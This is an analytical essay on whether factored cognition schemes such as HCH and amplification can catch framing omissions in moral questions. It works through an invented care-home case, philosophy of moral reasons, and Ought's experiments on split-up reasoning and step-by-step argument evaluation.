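# Framing errors at the root of factored moral deliberation, and whether answerers lower down can correct them

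## How a moral question is split, and how the first split can leave something out

Factored cognition is a method of solving a problem by splitting it into small pieces. A different person, or a different copy of an AI model, works on each piece and knows little about the rest. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers hoped that many short contributions could add up to better reasoning than any single person manages, and that AI models could learn to make the contributions themselves.

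The method has a particular weakness with moral questions. Somebody has to decide at the outset which smaller questions to ask, and if that decision leaves out an important reason, the verdict can be wrong even though everyone further down does good work. How far to trust the method with a moral question therefore depends in part on whether the people further down can notice the gap from their own part of the case and get the question changed.

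### Amplification and HCH

Ought, a non-profit that did much of the early work on factored cognition, introduces the method on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions that a person can answer in fifteen minutes with a computer, then lets that person hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves during the same fifteen minutes. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the original and also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but the original gets its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Amplification in general means making a question-answerer more capable by letting it put subquestions to copies of itself. If every copy can call on 100 further copies, two steps bring in 10,100 helpers, each of whom thinks for at most fifteen minutes.

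*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the thought experiment into a way of training AI. A human H receives a question and picks a subquestion, which the current AI model X answers. H reads the answer, picks another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, then writes the final answer. X learns to predict the answers that H and X produce together, which makes it a better assistant for later questions. At the start X answers at random, so H has to work out the answer without useful help.

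In this process, the only standard for a good answer lies in how the human coordinates the copies of X and combines their answers, a step that, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "usually involves both facts and value judgments". They wanted a method for tasks that nobody can score, so there is no score to reveal a consideration that the human forgot to ask about.

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, which dates from 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) takes the idea to its limit. He imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build the ideal version, so Christiano also lists versions that replace the perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or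 a market.

Vaniver points out in a comment on the post that if every Hugh passes his question on, no work gets done anywhere in the tower. The tower works if each Hugh answers what he can and divides the rest. A Hugh given a mathematical conjecture might see that he could prove it using lemmas A, B and C. He sends each lemma to a separate copy of himself, who may need smaller lemmas in turn. The copies pass proofs and disproofs back up until the first Hugh can write his conclusion.

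The result is a tree. The participant at the top, called the root, receives the original question and makes the first split. Anyone who splits a question and combines the answers is an asker, and anyone who receives a subquestion is an answerer. An answerer who splits the subquestion further is also an asker.

### Why HCH was meant to capture enlightened judgment

A person's answer to a hard moral question after a minute's thought is a poor guide to what they would conclude after considering everything relevant. Nobody can observe that considered judgment, and it is hard to define. HCH defines it as the answer the person would give with unlimited help from copies who think as they do. Christiano therefore offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. He hoped that workable versions would stay true to the person's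 judgment, at least for someone "suitably prudent and wise".

His earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives the construction in more detail. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to work on it, with access to an oracle J that answers any other question at once. R[Q, J] is the answer the person finally gives. If J already returns what the person would say with J's help, so that J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every Q, then further reflection leaves the person's views unchanged, and J reflects their considered judgment.

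This equation tests whether a judgment is stable, but a stable judgment can still be incomplete. Christiano started from a wish to learn the right answer to "each related question that I can think of", so a question the person doesn't think of never reaches the oracle. If someone doesn't think to ask about promises, J's verdict leaves them out, consulting J doesn't introduce them, and the equation still holds.

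In chess, the essay's cleanest example, the person finds out whether White wins from some position by asking J about the position that follows each possible move. This split leaves nothing out because the rules of chess determine the complete list of moves. A moral question comes with no such list, so the first split can miss something.

Christiano's reply to this kind of worry is that a sensible adult, unlike a four-year-old, knows to ask how to approach a question, and can also ask the oracle for considerations they may have overlooked. This is a good reply for the ideal version, in which a question can be a file of up to a gigabyte, so the asker can include the whole case. It is weaker for the practical versions, which sharply limit what each answerer reads.

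### How little an answerer sees

In Ought's talk on factored cognition (2018), the practical unit is a workspace, which presents one question to one user. The user can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions, each of which a different user answers in a separate workspace. Only the question, anything attached to it, and the answer pass between them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* sums up the answerer's job: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." The answerer therefore serves the asker directly above, who may not have understood the original question well.

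Askers share long material through a pointer, a reference whose contents the answerer sees only after opening it. For example, an asker who wants to know why the protagonist of a book crashed the car cannot paste the whole book into the question, so the asker attaches a pointer to it. The answerer can open the pointer or pass it on unopened. An answerer's slice is everything that answerer can see, which includes the subquestion and the material that comes with it.

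Ought's first trials with people split questions into very small pieces of work. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, nearly all on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it. The time limit seemed to make the problems harder than necessary, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters in and out. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours when split up. Ought drew no firm conclusion about whether the method works, and the sessions did not test it on moral questions.

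The designers wanted slices of this kind because training a machine on human deliberation requires a record of everything that shaped each decision. Someone who works on a case for a week builds up an understanding that no transcript captures, but fifteen minutes in one workspace is too short for that. Ought also thinks short messages make automation easier and reduce one class of security vulnerability.

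Another reason Christiano and colleagues give for splitting questions is that some material is too long for any human expert to read. Their example is asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. They write that answering requires understanding the whole document, but a person might be able to split the question after reading only parts of it. For moral questions, this is the assumption to worry about, because the root answerer decides what matters before reading the whole file. Their experiments could not test this assumption, because they used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written program split the questions.

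Language-model systems built in 2026 have much the same structure, mainly for efficiency. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent, the counterpart of an answerer, never sees the original problem, and the delegating agent sees only the subagents' reports. The delegating agent can send out several rounds of tasks, but its instructions forbid further delegation in the last step. *SemaClaw* (2026) argues for this structure on engineering grounds, because the delegating agent keeps a high-level view and its context does not swell as the task grows.

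Models do not always split a question well without training. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a smaller Qwen model delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they read the entire document at once, and sometimes they passed the exact original question to a subagent, which leaves nothing out but doesn't divide the work. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better. The researchers eventually taught a splitting strategy by example.

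### Ana's case

Ana is 84, has mild dementia and has fallen twice. Her son asks whether to move her to a care home, and his question comes with a long file.

Christiano and colleagues split a comparable choice, between two designs for a public transit system, into the usefulness of each design, its total cost, and a search for risks or other problems. A root who hasn't read the whole file might split Ana's case similarly, into questions about safety, money and the family. The subquestions are below, each with the slice that goes to its answerer and a correct answer.

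| Subquestion | Slice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is medically safer? | The medical record | The care home, where staff are on hand day and night |
| What does each option cost? | The accounts | The care home costs more, but Ana can afford it |
| How does each option affect the son's family? | The son's letter | A move would relieve a household under strain |

The root weighs the extra cost against the gain in safety and the relief to the family, and tells the son to move her. Each step is reasonable, but the verdict is wrong because nobody asked one of the questions it depends on.

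Nobody asked what Ana wants, or whether she can still decide for herself. Mild dementia does not necessarily mean that she cannot. If she understands the choice and refuses to go, greater safety and a relieved household are no longer enough to justify moving her. A consideration here is a fact or reason that counts for or against a moral verdict. Ana's wishes and her ability to decide are an expected consideration, which means that they usually matter in cases of this kind, so anyone who has thought about care homes would think of them from general knowledge.

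Page 9 of the file records that the son promised Ana she could stay at home if she paid his debts, and that she paid them. No subquestion points to page 9, and the son's letter does not mention the promise. The promise is a case-specific consideration, meaning that it matters only because of a particular fact in the file. Nobody would guess it from general knowledge about old age. It gives Ana a claim on her son that goes beyond her preferences, and it should lower the weight that the root gives to his convenience.

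The last omission is harder to see because each of its parts is visible and unremarkable on its own. The medical record says that a neighbour found Ana after both falls, and the accounts show monthly payments to that same neighbour. Neighbours do find people, and old people do pay for help with the garden, but together these facts suggest that Ana pays someone to look in on her. This is a combined consideration, meaning one that appears only when facts from two or more slices are put together. It changes what "staying at home" means, because the root compared the care home with an old woman living alone, and Ana may have regular help. The inference could be wrong, but it is easy to check and important enough to be worth checking.

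Someone who had read the whole file would tell the son to talk to his mother, take his promise seriously, and find out what the neighbour does and whether she could do more. They would not tell him to move his mother now. Yet all the answers in the table remain true. The care home is medically safer, it costs more, and the son's family is tired.

A first split is a framing error if it leaves out a consideration that could change the verdict. In its taxonomy, Ought gave a similar warning that if the human at the top "screws up, the overall answer will be wrong". People can reduce their own responsibility by doing only a little of the work and delegating the rest, but they still have to choose the pieces well, and a "bad decomposition" can affect the whole computation. The same text describes how a large tree of people might fail even though "none of them take actions that locally look like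 mistakes", because nobody in it has the big picture.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a related example. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of AI agents proposes getting more views as a subgoal, and a second group pursues views competently without understanding their purpose, for instance by counting every view three times. The problem there is that the subgoal is a poor stand-in for the goal, whereas in Ana's case each subquestion is worth asking but others are missing.

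Adding more answerers does not fix this by itself. An answerer who splits a subquestion further can hand down only material from their own slice, including whatever they could reach by opening its pointers. However deep the tree grows, everyone below the root works from the three original slices and their general knowledge of the world. Page 9 is not in those slices or reachable from them, so no answerer below the root would read it. A pointer to the complete file would put the page within reach, though somebody would still need a reason to open it.

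The two facts about the neighbour, by contrast, are both inside the union, one in S₁ and the other in S₂, but no answerer sees both. They can be combined only at the root, and only if each answer includes its fact. An answerer asked which option is medically safer has no particular reason to mention who found Ana on the floor.

### Omissions, wrong answers and false premises

An omission is easy to confuse with two other faults, and the remedies differ.

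Suppose the answerer with the accounts adds up the care-home fees incorrectly. The question was good and only the answer is wrong, so repetition helps, because anyone with the same slice can redo the sum. The FAQ calls the general technique reliability amplification, which means combining agents who are right only some of the time, say 80%, into a group that is right far more often. For example, if each answerer is right with probability 0.8 on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and a majority vote of five with probability 0.942. Copies of one person will share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller. Repetition doesn't help at all when the question omits something, because even a thousand perfect answers to "Which option is medically safer?" would cover only medical safety.

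Or suppose the root question is how soon Ana can move into the care home she has chosen, when she has chosen none. Now the question has a false premise, so no date would be a correct answer, and the answerer should reject the premise. The answerer at least has a definite claim to check, and the slice may hold evidence against that claim, such as a doctor's note that Ana has refused to visit any home.

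The three subquestions about Ana state nothing false, and each has a correct answer, so answerers have nothing to dispute. The fault is in the set of questions as a whole, which no answerer sees. Answerers would have something to dispute if the root stated what the split covers. For example, if the root had written "Safety, cost and the family's situation are all that matters here; which option is safer?", the omission would also have been a false statement, and the answerer with the medical record could have objected to it.

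Training can make an omission permanent. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions a human expert will ask, and let it ask most of them to save the expert's time. If the expert regularly forgot to ask what the patient wants, the model would learn to leave that question out in every similar case.

A better answer corrects a wrong one, and rewording a question corrects a false premise, but fixing an omission requires another question or another page in an answerer's slice. In Ana's case, only the root can add either. An answerer who suspects that something is missing has to say more than is needed to answer the subquestion, and that message has to reach the root. The answerer first needs a reason for the suspicion, and has only a medical record, a set of accounts or a letter in which to find one.

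## What an answerer can infer from one part of a case

An answerer who receives Ana's medical record and the question "Which option is medically safer?" can use the record and general knowledge about old age, families and care homes. Whether that is enough to detect a framing error depends on whether a sound first split would have given the answerer a different slice of the case.

### Slices that look the same

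The whole case, c, consists of the file and the root's way of splitting the question. For a subquestion q, the answerer reads a slice of the case, s = f(c, q), and raises a challenge with probability p(s). The answerer's general knowledge and skill help determine the function p, but this particular case can affect the probability of a challenge only through s.

Suppose the split in case c₁ leaves out something that could change the verdict, while the split in case c₀ leaves out nothing. If f(c₁, q) = f(c₀, q), then p is the same in both cases, so an answerer who would challenge c₁ with a probability of 30% would challenge c₀ with the same probability. For such a pair, the hit rate (how often an omission draws a challenge) equals the false-alarm rate (how often a sound case draws one). A cleverer or more suspicious answerer can only change both rates by the same amount.

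In its 2018 talk, Ought treats the person in a workspace as a stateless map from contexts to actions, where a context is everything the workspace displays. As a first step towards automation, it proposes storing every action and reusing it when the same context recurs, instead of asking a person again. Two cases that produce the same context would then get the same reply.

Answerers normally meet many different cases, and an omission may make some slices more common without giving itself away in any one of them. Across a population of cases, the hit rate is the sum of P(s | omission) × p(s) over all slices, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of P(s | sound) × p(s). The gap between the two rates can never exceed

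D = ½ Σ |P(s | omission) − P(s | sound)|,

which statisticians call the total variation distance. D is 0 if omissions leave no trace in the slices and 1 if no slice can come from both kinds of case. For example, an answerer who challenges 40% of omissions and 10% of sound cases must be receiving slices for which D is at least 0.3. Telling answerers to be more vigilant does not raise D, although giving them more to read may.

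### Ana's three omissions

An answerer would expect Ana's wishes to matter, and the words "mild dementia" in the medical record are another reason to ask whether she can decide for herself.

But although the answerer knows from general knowledge that Ana's wishes matter, it still can't tell that the root forgot to ask about them, because the medical slice would have been exactly the same if the root had sent a fourth person to find out. At most, the answerer can usefully write "Make sure that somebody asks Ana", and some of those messages will reach roots that have already done so. The root can quickly recognize these false alarms by checking its own short list of subquestions.

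Attaching that list to every slice would remove the ambiguity, because the sound split and the faulty one would then produce different slices. Ought's taxonomy describes a more ambitious version, a "reflect" command that turns the tree of workspaces into data for other helpers to examine. If the data include the workspaces above its own, an answerer can look up what the asker was trying to do. Ought warns that reasoning about a large tree may be as hard as the original problem, because each helper still sees only a small part of it.

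Answerers who see only the three slices cannot infer the promise on page 9. A second file could be identical to Ana's except that page 9 is a receipt for roof repairs. If the accounts in the slice begin after Ana paid her son's debts, they contain no trace of the payment. All three slices are then the same for both files, and so is anything that further helpers could derive from them. An answerer might routinely ask whether the son has promised Ana anything. This is a good question, but the answerer would also ask it about the file with the roof receipt, so asking it is not evidence that a promise exists.

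The neighbour falls in between. Suppose that a neighbour found the patient in 30% of files like this one, and that 10% of files show regular payments to that neighbour. If the two facts are independent, both occur in 3% of files. An answerer who sees only the medical record can raise the probability of both from 3% to 10%, one who sees only the accounts can raise it to 30%, and someone who sees both documents can see both facts. But if the answerer with the medical record reported a paid helper every time a neighbour found someone on the floor, nine out of ten reports would be wrong.

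Some combined considerations leave no hint in any single part of the case. Suppose the medical record and the accounts each name the relative who may act for Ana, and trouble arises only if they name different people. If each document is equally likely to name the son or the daughter, independently of the other, then reading one name leaves the chance of a conflict at 50%. D is 0 for each slice alone and 1 for the two together. Having more people read the same document would not help, but one person who read both would know whether the names conflict.

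### When an answerer can open the file

An answerer can discover more of this with a pointer to the complete file. But until someone opens it, a pointer to the file with the promise looks the same as a pointer to the file with the roof receipt. Ought uses this to save work, since a reply given without opening a pointer can be reused when that pointer leads to different contents. Because unopened pointers look the same, an answerer also can't base the decision to open page 9 on what is on page 9.

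With the pointer, an answerer who already thinks that Ana's consent matters can search the file for a doctor's assessment or a note of what she has said. The answerer can't tell from it whether the root has asked about her wishes elsewhere, unless the file also includes the list of subquestions.

Being able to search the file helps more with the neighbour, because a fact in the slice gives the answerer a reason to look further. An answerer who reads that the same neighbour found Ana twice may wonder how the neighbour came to be there, search the file for the name, and find the monthly payments. That answerer can then connect the two facts without waiting for the root to do it.

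The medical record contains no such clue to the promise. Suppose one file in five contains a page that would change the verdict, and that page is equally likely to be any of 100. The chance that a given page would change the verdict is then 0.2%. An answerer with a few minutes for a medical question has little reason to read page 9.

Reading at random is slow, even if the page is certainly in the file. An answerer with time to read five of 100 pages has a 5% chance of finding it. Ten answerers who each choose five pages independently have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and if they divide the file between them, the chance rises to 50%. Ten copies that all choose the same five pages still have only a 5% chance.

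A table of contents with the entry "agreement about the house" would work better than any of these arrangements. So would a standing instruction to search every file for promises, since searching for the word may take only seconds. Both would give the answerer a reason to open the page before knowing what is on it.

### How much ten answerers add

If one answerer often misses an omission, the natural remedy is to ask several.

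Suppose the first split leaves out something important in 20% of cases, and one answerer flags 40% of these omissions and raises a false alarm in 10% of the remaining cases. These rates are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and real ones have to come from experiments. Suppose also, optimistically, that every flag reaches the root.

Out of 1,000 cases, 200 contain an omission, and 80 of those are flagged. Of the 800 sound cases, 80 are also flagged. A flagged case therefore has a 50% chance of containing an omission. The absence of a flag lowers the risk only slightly, from 20% to about 14%, because 120 of the 840 unflagged cases contain an omission.

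With ten answerers, the root has to choose how many flags to require before acting. Assume the answerers judge independently, given whether the case is sound or contains an omission. If the root acts on a single flag, it will act on 99% of cases with an omission, because the chance that all ten miss the omission is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But it will also act on 65% of sound cases, because the chance that none of the ten flags a sound case is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The results for higher thresholds come from the binomial distribution.

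| The root acts on | Omissions caught | Sound cases in which the rule fires | Chance of a real omission when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag of a single answerer | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| At least one flag from ten | 99% | 65% | 28% |
| At least two flags from ten | 95% | 26% | 47% |
| At least three flags from ten | 83% | 7% | 75% |
| At least four flags from ten | 62% | 1% | 92% |

If the root acted on every flag, it would reopen most of its sound splits. Waiting for three flags looks much better, since it catches twice as many omissions as one answerer does and raises fewer false alarms. Ten mediocre answerers can therefore detect omissions well as a group, provided they judge independently.

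Copies are unlikely to be independent, however. If ten identical copies receive the same slice and always respond to it in the same way, they all flag the case or all stay silent. Every threshold from one to ten then gives the result in the first row of the table: 40%, 10% and 50%. A system that stores and reuses replies would run only one of the ten. In its talk, Ought assumes for simplicity that all its human participants are essentially identical, and calls this assumption "obviously false". People differ enough for extra opinions to be worth having, but the assumption is much closer to the truth for copies of one AI model, which may also share moral blind spots.

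Partial independence gives an intermediate result. If the ten behave like one person in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the three-flag rule catches 62% of omissions, fires in 9% of sound cases, and is right 64% of the time when it fires.

The table also depends on a second, unstated assumption, that all omissions are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half of them concern expected considerations, such as Ana's wishes, and that each answerer flags those 70% of the time. The other half resemble the promise on page 9 and leave no trace in any slice, so each answerer flags them 10% of the time, the same rate as for sound cases. The average hit rate is still 40%. But with ten independent answerers, the three-flag rule now catches almost every omission of an expected consideration and only 7% of the hidden ones, so it catches 53% overall instead of 83%.

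No threshold can detect hidden omissions when the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, because any rule for counting flags is then triggered equally often whether or not there is an omission, however many answerers there are. A single detection rate averaged over all kinds of omission would therefore be a poor guide to how much extra answerers can help.

### When a fact's importance depends on the rest of the case

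The argument so far assumes that a person who reads a fact can tell whether it matters. The neighbour's monthly payment suggests otherwise, because it matters only alongside the medical record. Some moral philosophers think nearly all moral reasons depend on context in this way.

Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) describes a framework that many writers on the subject share. It starts with plain facts about an action, for example that it would break a promise. Some of these facts give reasons for or against the action, and each reason has a weight. The balance of the reasons makes the action right or wrong. The rest of the case can change whether a fact gives a reason and how the reasons combine.

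According to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or may not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may no longer count as a reason at all, which is different from still counting but being outweighed by something more important. The encyclopedia also describes facts that enable a reason, such as an audience that will enjoy the joke, and facts that strengthen one, such as an overly sombre mood that the joke would break.

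The son's letter can mislead an answerer in the same way. The son writes truthfully that a move would relieve his household, and an answerer who reads only the letter will count this in favour of the move. But the promise on page 9 makes that relief a weaker reason, or perhaps no reason at all, so the answerer overrates the relief despite reading the letter correctly.

On Dancy's view, an answerer can fail to recognise a consideration that is already in the slice, because what makes it matter is outside the slice. A wider slice helps, but no list drawn up in advance guarantees that the answerer will know which extra pages to read. However, holism claims only that a consideration can count differently in different cases, which allows some facts to count the same way in every case anyone meets in practice. Dancy also accepts that some considerations have a default status. For example, an explanation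 is needed when pain isn't bad, but not when it is. Such defaults are enough for an answerer to raise expected considerations, even if they sometimes mislead.

Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) identifies a different kind of dependence, in how considerations combine. Kagan attacks the assumption that each factor in a case makes its own positive or negative contribution, and that the moral status of the act is the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, one of his objections is to ask why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

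He had in mind arguments like James Rachels's, in which Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy face down in the water and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* compares this with a pair of cases that suggests the opposite. A mountain rescuer driving two injured people to hospital sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped. If the rescuer stopped to free him, the two passengers would die, and it seems permissible to drive on. In the other version, the boulder blocks the road, and the rescuer can reach the hospital only by pushing it onto Charlie, which seems clearly wrong. Both pairs contrast doing harm with allowing it, but the contrast appears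 to make no difference in the bathroom cases and a decisive one in the mountain cases. Kagan argues that Rachels's method relies on the false assumption that a factor that matters anywhere makes the same difference everywhere.

A root that adds up separate answers relies on the assumption that Kagan rejects, and this can lead it astray. Suppose, using invented weights, that greater safety counts +6 in favour of moving Ana, relief for the family +3, and the extra cost −2. The root gets +7 and recommends the move. Now suppose that Ana understands the choice and refuses.

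If her refusal only adds −4, the total is +3 and the verdict stands. If it also halves the weight of her safety, since she may take risks with her own life, and cancels the weight of her son's relief, the total becomes 3 + 0 − 2 − 4 = −3 and the verdict reverses. In the second case, omitting her refusal leaves out the −4 and also gives the wrong weight to answers the root has already received. Someone who sees only the medical record could not know that it should contribute 3 instead of 6.

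Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, replies that only a naive kind of addition fails. His example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if vicious. Let G mean that someone is virtuous and H that they are happy. Under naive addition, the value of G and H together is v(G) + v(H), so happiness must make the same difference to everyone, contrary to Kant.

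But naive addition also leads to absurdity. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so v(X) would have to equal 2v(X), and everything would be worth zero. Brown avoids the double counting by adding only parts that don't overlap:

v(G and H) = v(G) + v(not-G or H).

This version is compatible with Kant's view, and Brown shows that it places almost no limits on how anyone values complete situations.

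The repair doesn't help an answerer who knows only that the person is happy. The term to add is v(not-G or H) if the person is virtuous and v(G or H) if the person is vicious. These may have quite different values, and the answerer must know whether G is true to choose between them. Brown may well be right that the sums can always be made to work, but people who each see a different part of the case could not supply the terms independently.

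According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Kagan concludes that moral theorists need a theory that helps them anticipate how factors interact. An asker needs something similar before splitting a question, because considerations that change each other's weight should go to the same answerer.

### Reasons that always count the same way

Many philosophers think Dancy exaggerates, and that some considerations always count the same way, for or against an act. If they are right, an answerer can recognise those considerations from a single page.

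*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) gives the classic version. Ross calls an act a prima facie duty if it would be a duty unless something else of moral importance were also true of it. If someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, their actual duty is to prevent the accident. The promise still counts, but preventing the accident matters more. Ross lists duties of fidelity (which include keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He doesn't claim the list is complete.

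On this view, anyone who reads page 9 can report that it matters without knowing the rest of the file. It falls under fidelity, because the son made a promise, and probably under gratitude, because his mother paid his debts. An answerer can also use the list to decide what to search for. "Has anyone made a promise that bears on this choice?" is a sensible question about any family's file, and it gives an answerer a reason to open page 9, which the medical record does not. An answerer without a pointer can still pass the question up, but the root will then receive it in every case.

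Ross doesn't think one page can settle what the son should do. The son's actual duty depends on the whole nature of the act, and Ross sees no general rule for ranking conflicting duties. The person deciding has to "study the situation as fully" as they can and form a considered opinion. So if every reason has a fixed direction, answerers can identify the reasons from their slices, but someone who sees the whole case still has to weigh them.

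Other critics of Dancy, including Brad Hooker, Roger Crisp, Joseph Raz and Jonathan Bennett, explain his examples using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "whole" reasons, which include the surrounding conditions. The reason for making the remark would then be that it is funny, inoffensive and likely to please this audience, and that reason could always count in favour. One worry is that reasons this large would seldom recur from one case to another. The proposal also helps answerers detect reasons less than it seems to, because a whole reason may have one part in the letter and another on page 9. It is then a combined consideration, and nobody with a single slice can recognise it.

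*Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book, objects that his examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. The humour of a remark, for instance, plausibly matters only because of something else, such as the pleasure it gives. It is much harder to believe that making an animal suffer could ever fail to count against an action. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, written with Richard Holton, Garrett Cullity takes the middle position that some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If he is right, answerers can report suffering wherever they find it, but should describe a fact like the son's relief without deciding how much it counts.

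Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that reasons depend on context, but deny that this defeats moral principles, because the dependence may itself follow rules. For example, Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. That rule is general, even though it makes the reason depend on context. McKeever and Ridge also argue that people could not judge new cases as well as they do unless a finite number of considerations served as reasons, with a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat them.

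If they are right, a checklist could in principle cover the interactions as well as the reasons. One entry might read: "Relief for a carer counts in favour of a move; check whether the carer has accepted anything in return for keeping the person at home." This would prompt the answerer who reads the son's letter to look for an agreement. Writing the whole list would be much harder, and an answerer with a few minutes could use only a small part of it. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely new circumstances, and a checklist based on familiar cases would fail there too.

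Berker argues against Dancy's more radical followers that if no finite rule governs how facts give rise to reasons, or how reasons combine into verdicts, it becomes unclear what it means to call something a reason. The same difficulty would make factored deliberation useless for moral questions. When an answerer reports that a fact counts against moving Ana, the root can use the report only if counting against an action is stably connected to the action's being wrong. The method therefore needs at least a modest generalism, in which many considerations usually count the same way from case to case.

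Holton's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, identifies the remaining difficulty. He suggests that a sound moral principle contains an unspoken clause, "that's it". The principle against lying then becomes "if an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong". The clause means that, given the facts of the case, no other moral principle overrides this one.

In Ana's case, the corresponding principle would be that if a care home is safer for someone, and that's it, the family should move them there. The medical record is enough to establish that the care home is safer. But "that's it" is a claim about everything else in the file, including page 9. The root hasn't read the file, yet it adds this claim when it turns three correct answers into a verdict.

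## Experiments on noticing what is missing

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments that put people in something like an answerer's position by giving them little time or little text. The studies tested whether people could solve a problem in pieces or recognise a bad step in an argument. None of them posed a moral question or set out to test whether anyone would notice a missing consideration.

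### Working with little time or little text

The reading-comprehension trials of 2018 totalled about 50 hours of work. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought splitting looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and expected the same people to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

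Because completing a full tree took so long, Ought introduced oracles, participants with all the background and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that would reveal least about the method. An oracle with Ana's file would know about the promise on page 9. But an oracle asked "Which option is medically safer?" is there to answer that question, and information about the promise reaches the root only if the oracle mentions it unasked. Ought's update gives no figures on how often participants volunteered such information.

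Another project from 2018, Relay, did not use a tree. Players took ten-minute turns at a programming puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems, and left their notes and code for the next player. Ought counted 98 users, who made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, give slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours of work, and estimate that one of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone. Each puzzle received about 70 minutes of work on average, which might have been enough for a single solver.

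The longest chain ran to 41 players and failed, probably in part because one faulty line of code survived to the last player. The bug was a visible mistake rather than an omission, since every player could read that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it. An answerer with a few minutes and a pointer to Ana's whole file would face the same difficulty. One player recalled in a comment on the write-up that reading the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took the whole ten minutes, and that most progress came when there was a clear next step. Clear next steps save time but give the next player less reason to reconsider the plan.

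In 2019 Ought turned from producing answers to checking them. For example, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which another judge with the same limit chose between the experts' replies. The rules forbade false quotations. More than 60 participants together spent over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought was still changing the set-up from week to week and was more interested in feedback on it than in success rates.

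These judges saw only part of the material, but they had help noticing gaps. The honest expert had read all of it and had a reason to point out whatever the other expert's answer left out. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be an adviser to the root who has read page 9. That adviser could help even if no answerer noticed anything.

### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a study that did measure accuracy. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the claim and chose quotations to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

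Each judge saw one step of the argument and never the review itself. For instance, a judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true given that evidence. At depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 the argument had subclaims between the claim and the quotations. The claim was rejected if any step failed. At least four people judged each step, and the 49 arguments in the analysis received 2,722 judgments.

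Ought combined the judgments on each step by comparing a percentile of them with a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
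| 1: claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the judges at depth 0 did little better than that. The evidence at the other depths helped, but Ought says that its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 really differ. Small changes to the rule also affected accuracy greatly, and it fell back to 0.55 with a mid-range percentile and a high threshold.

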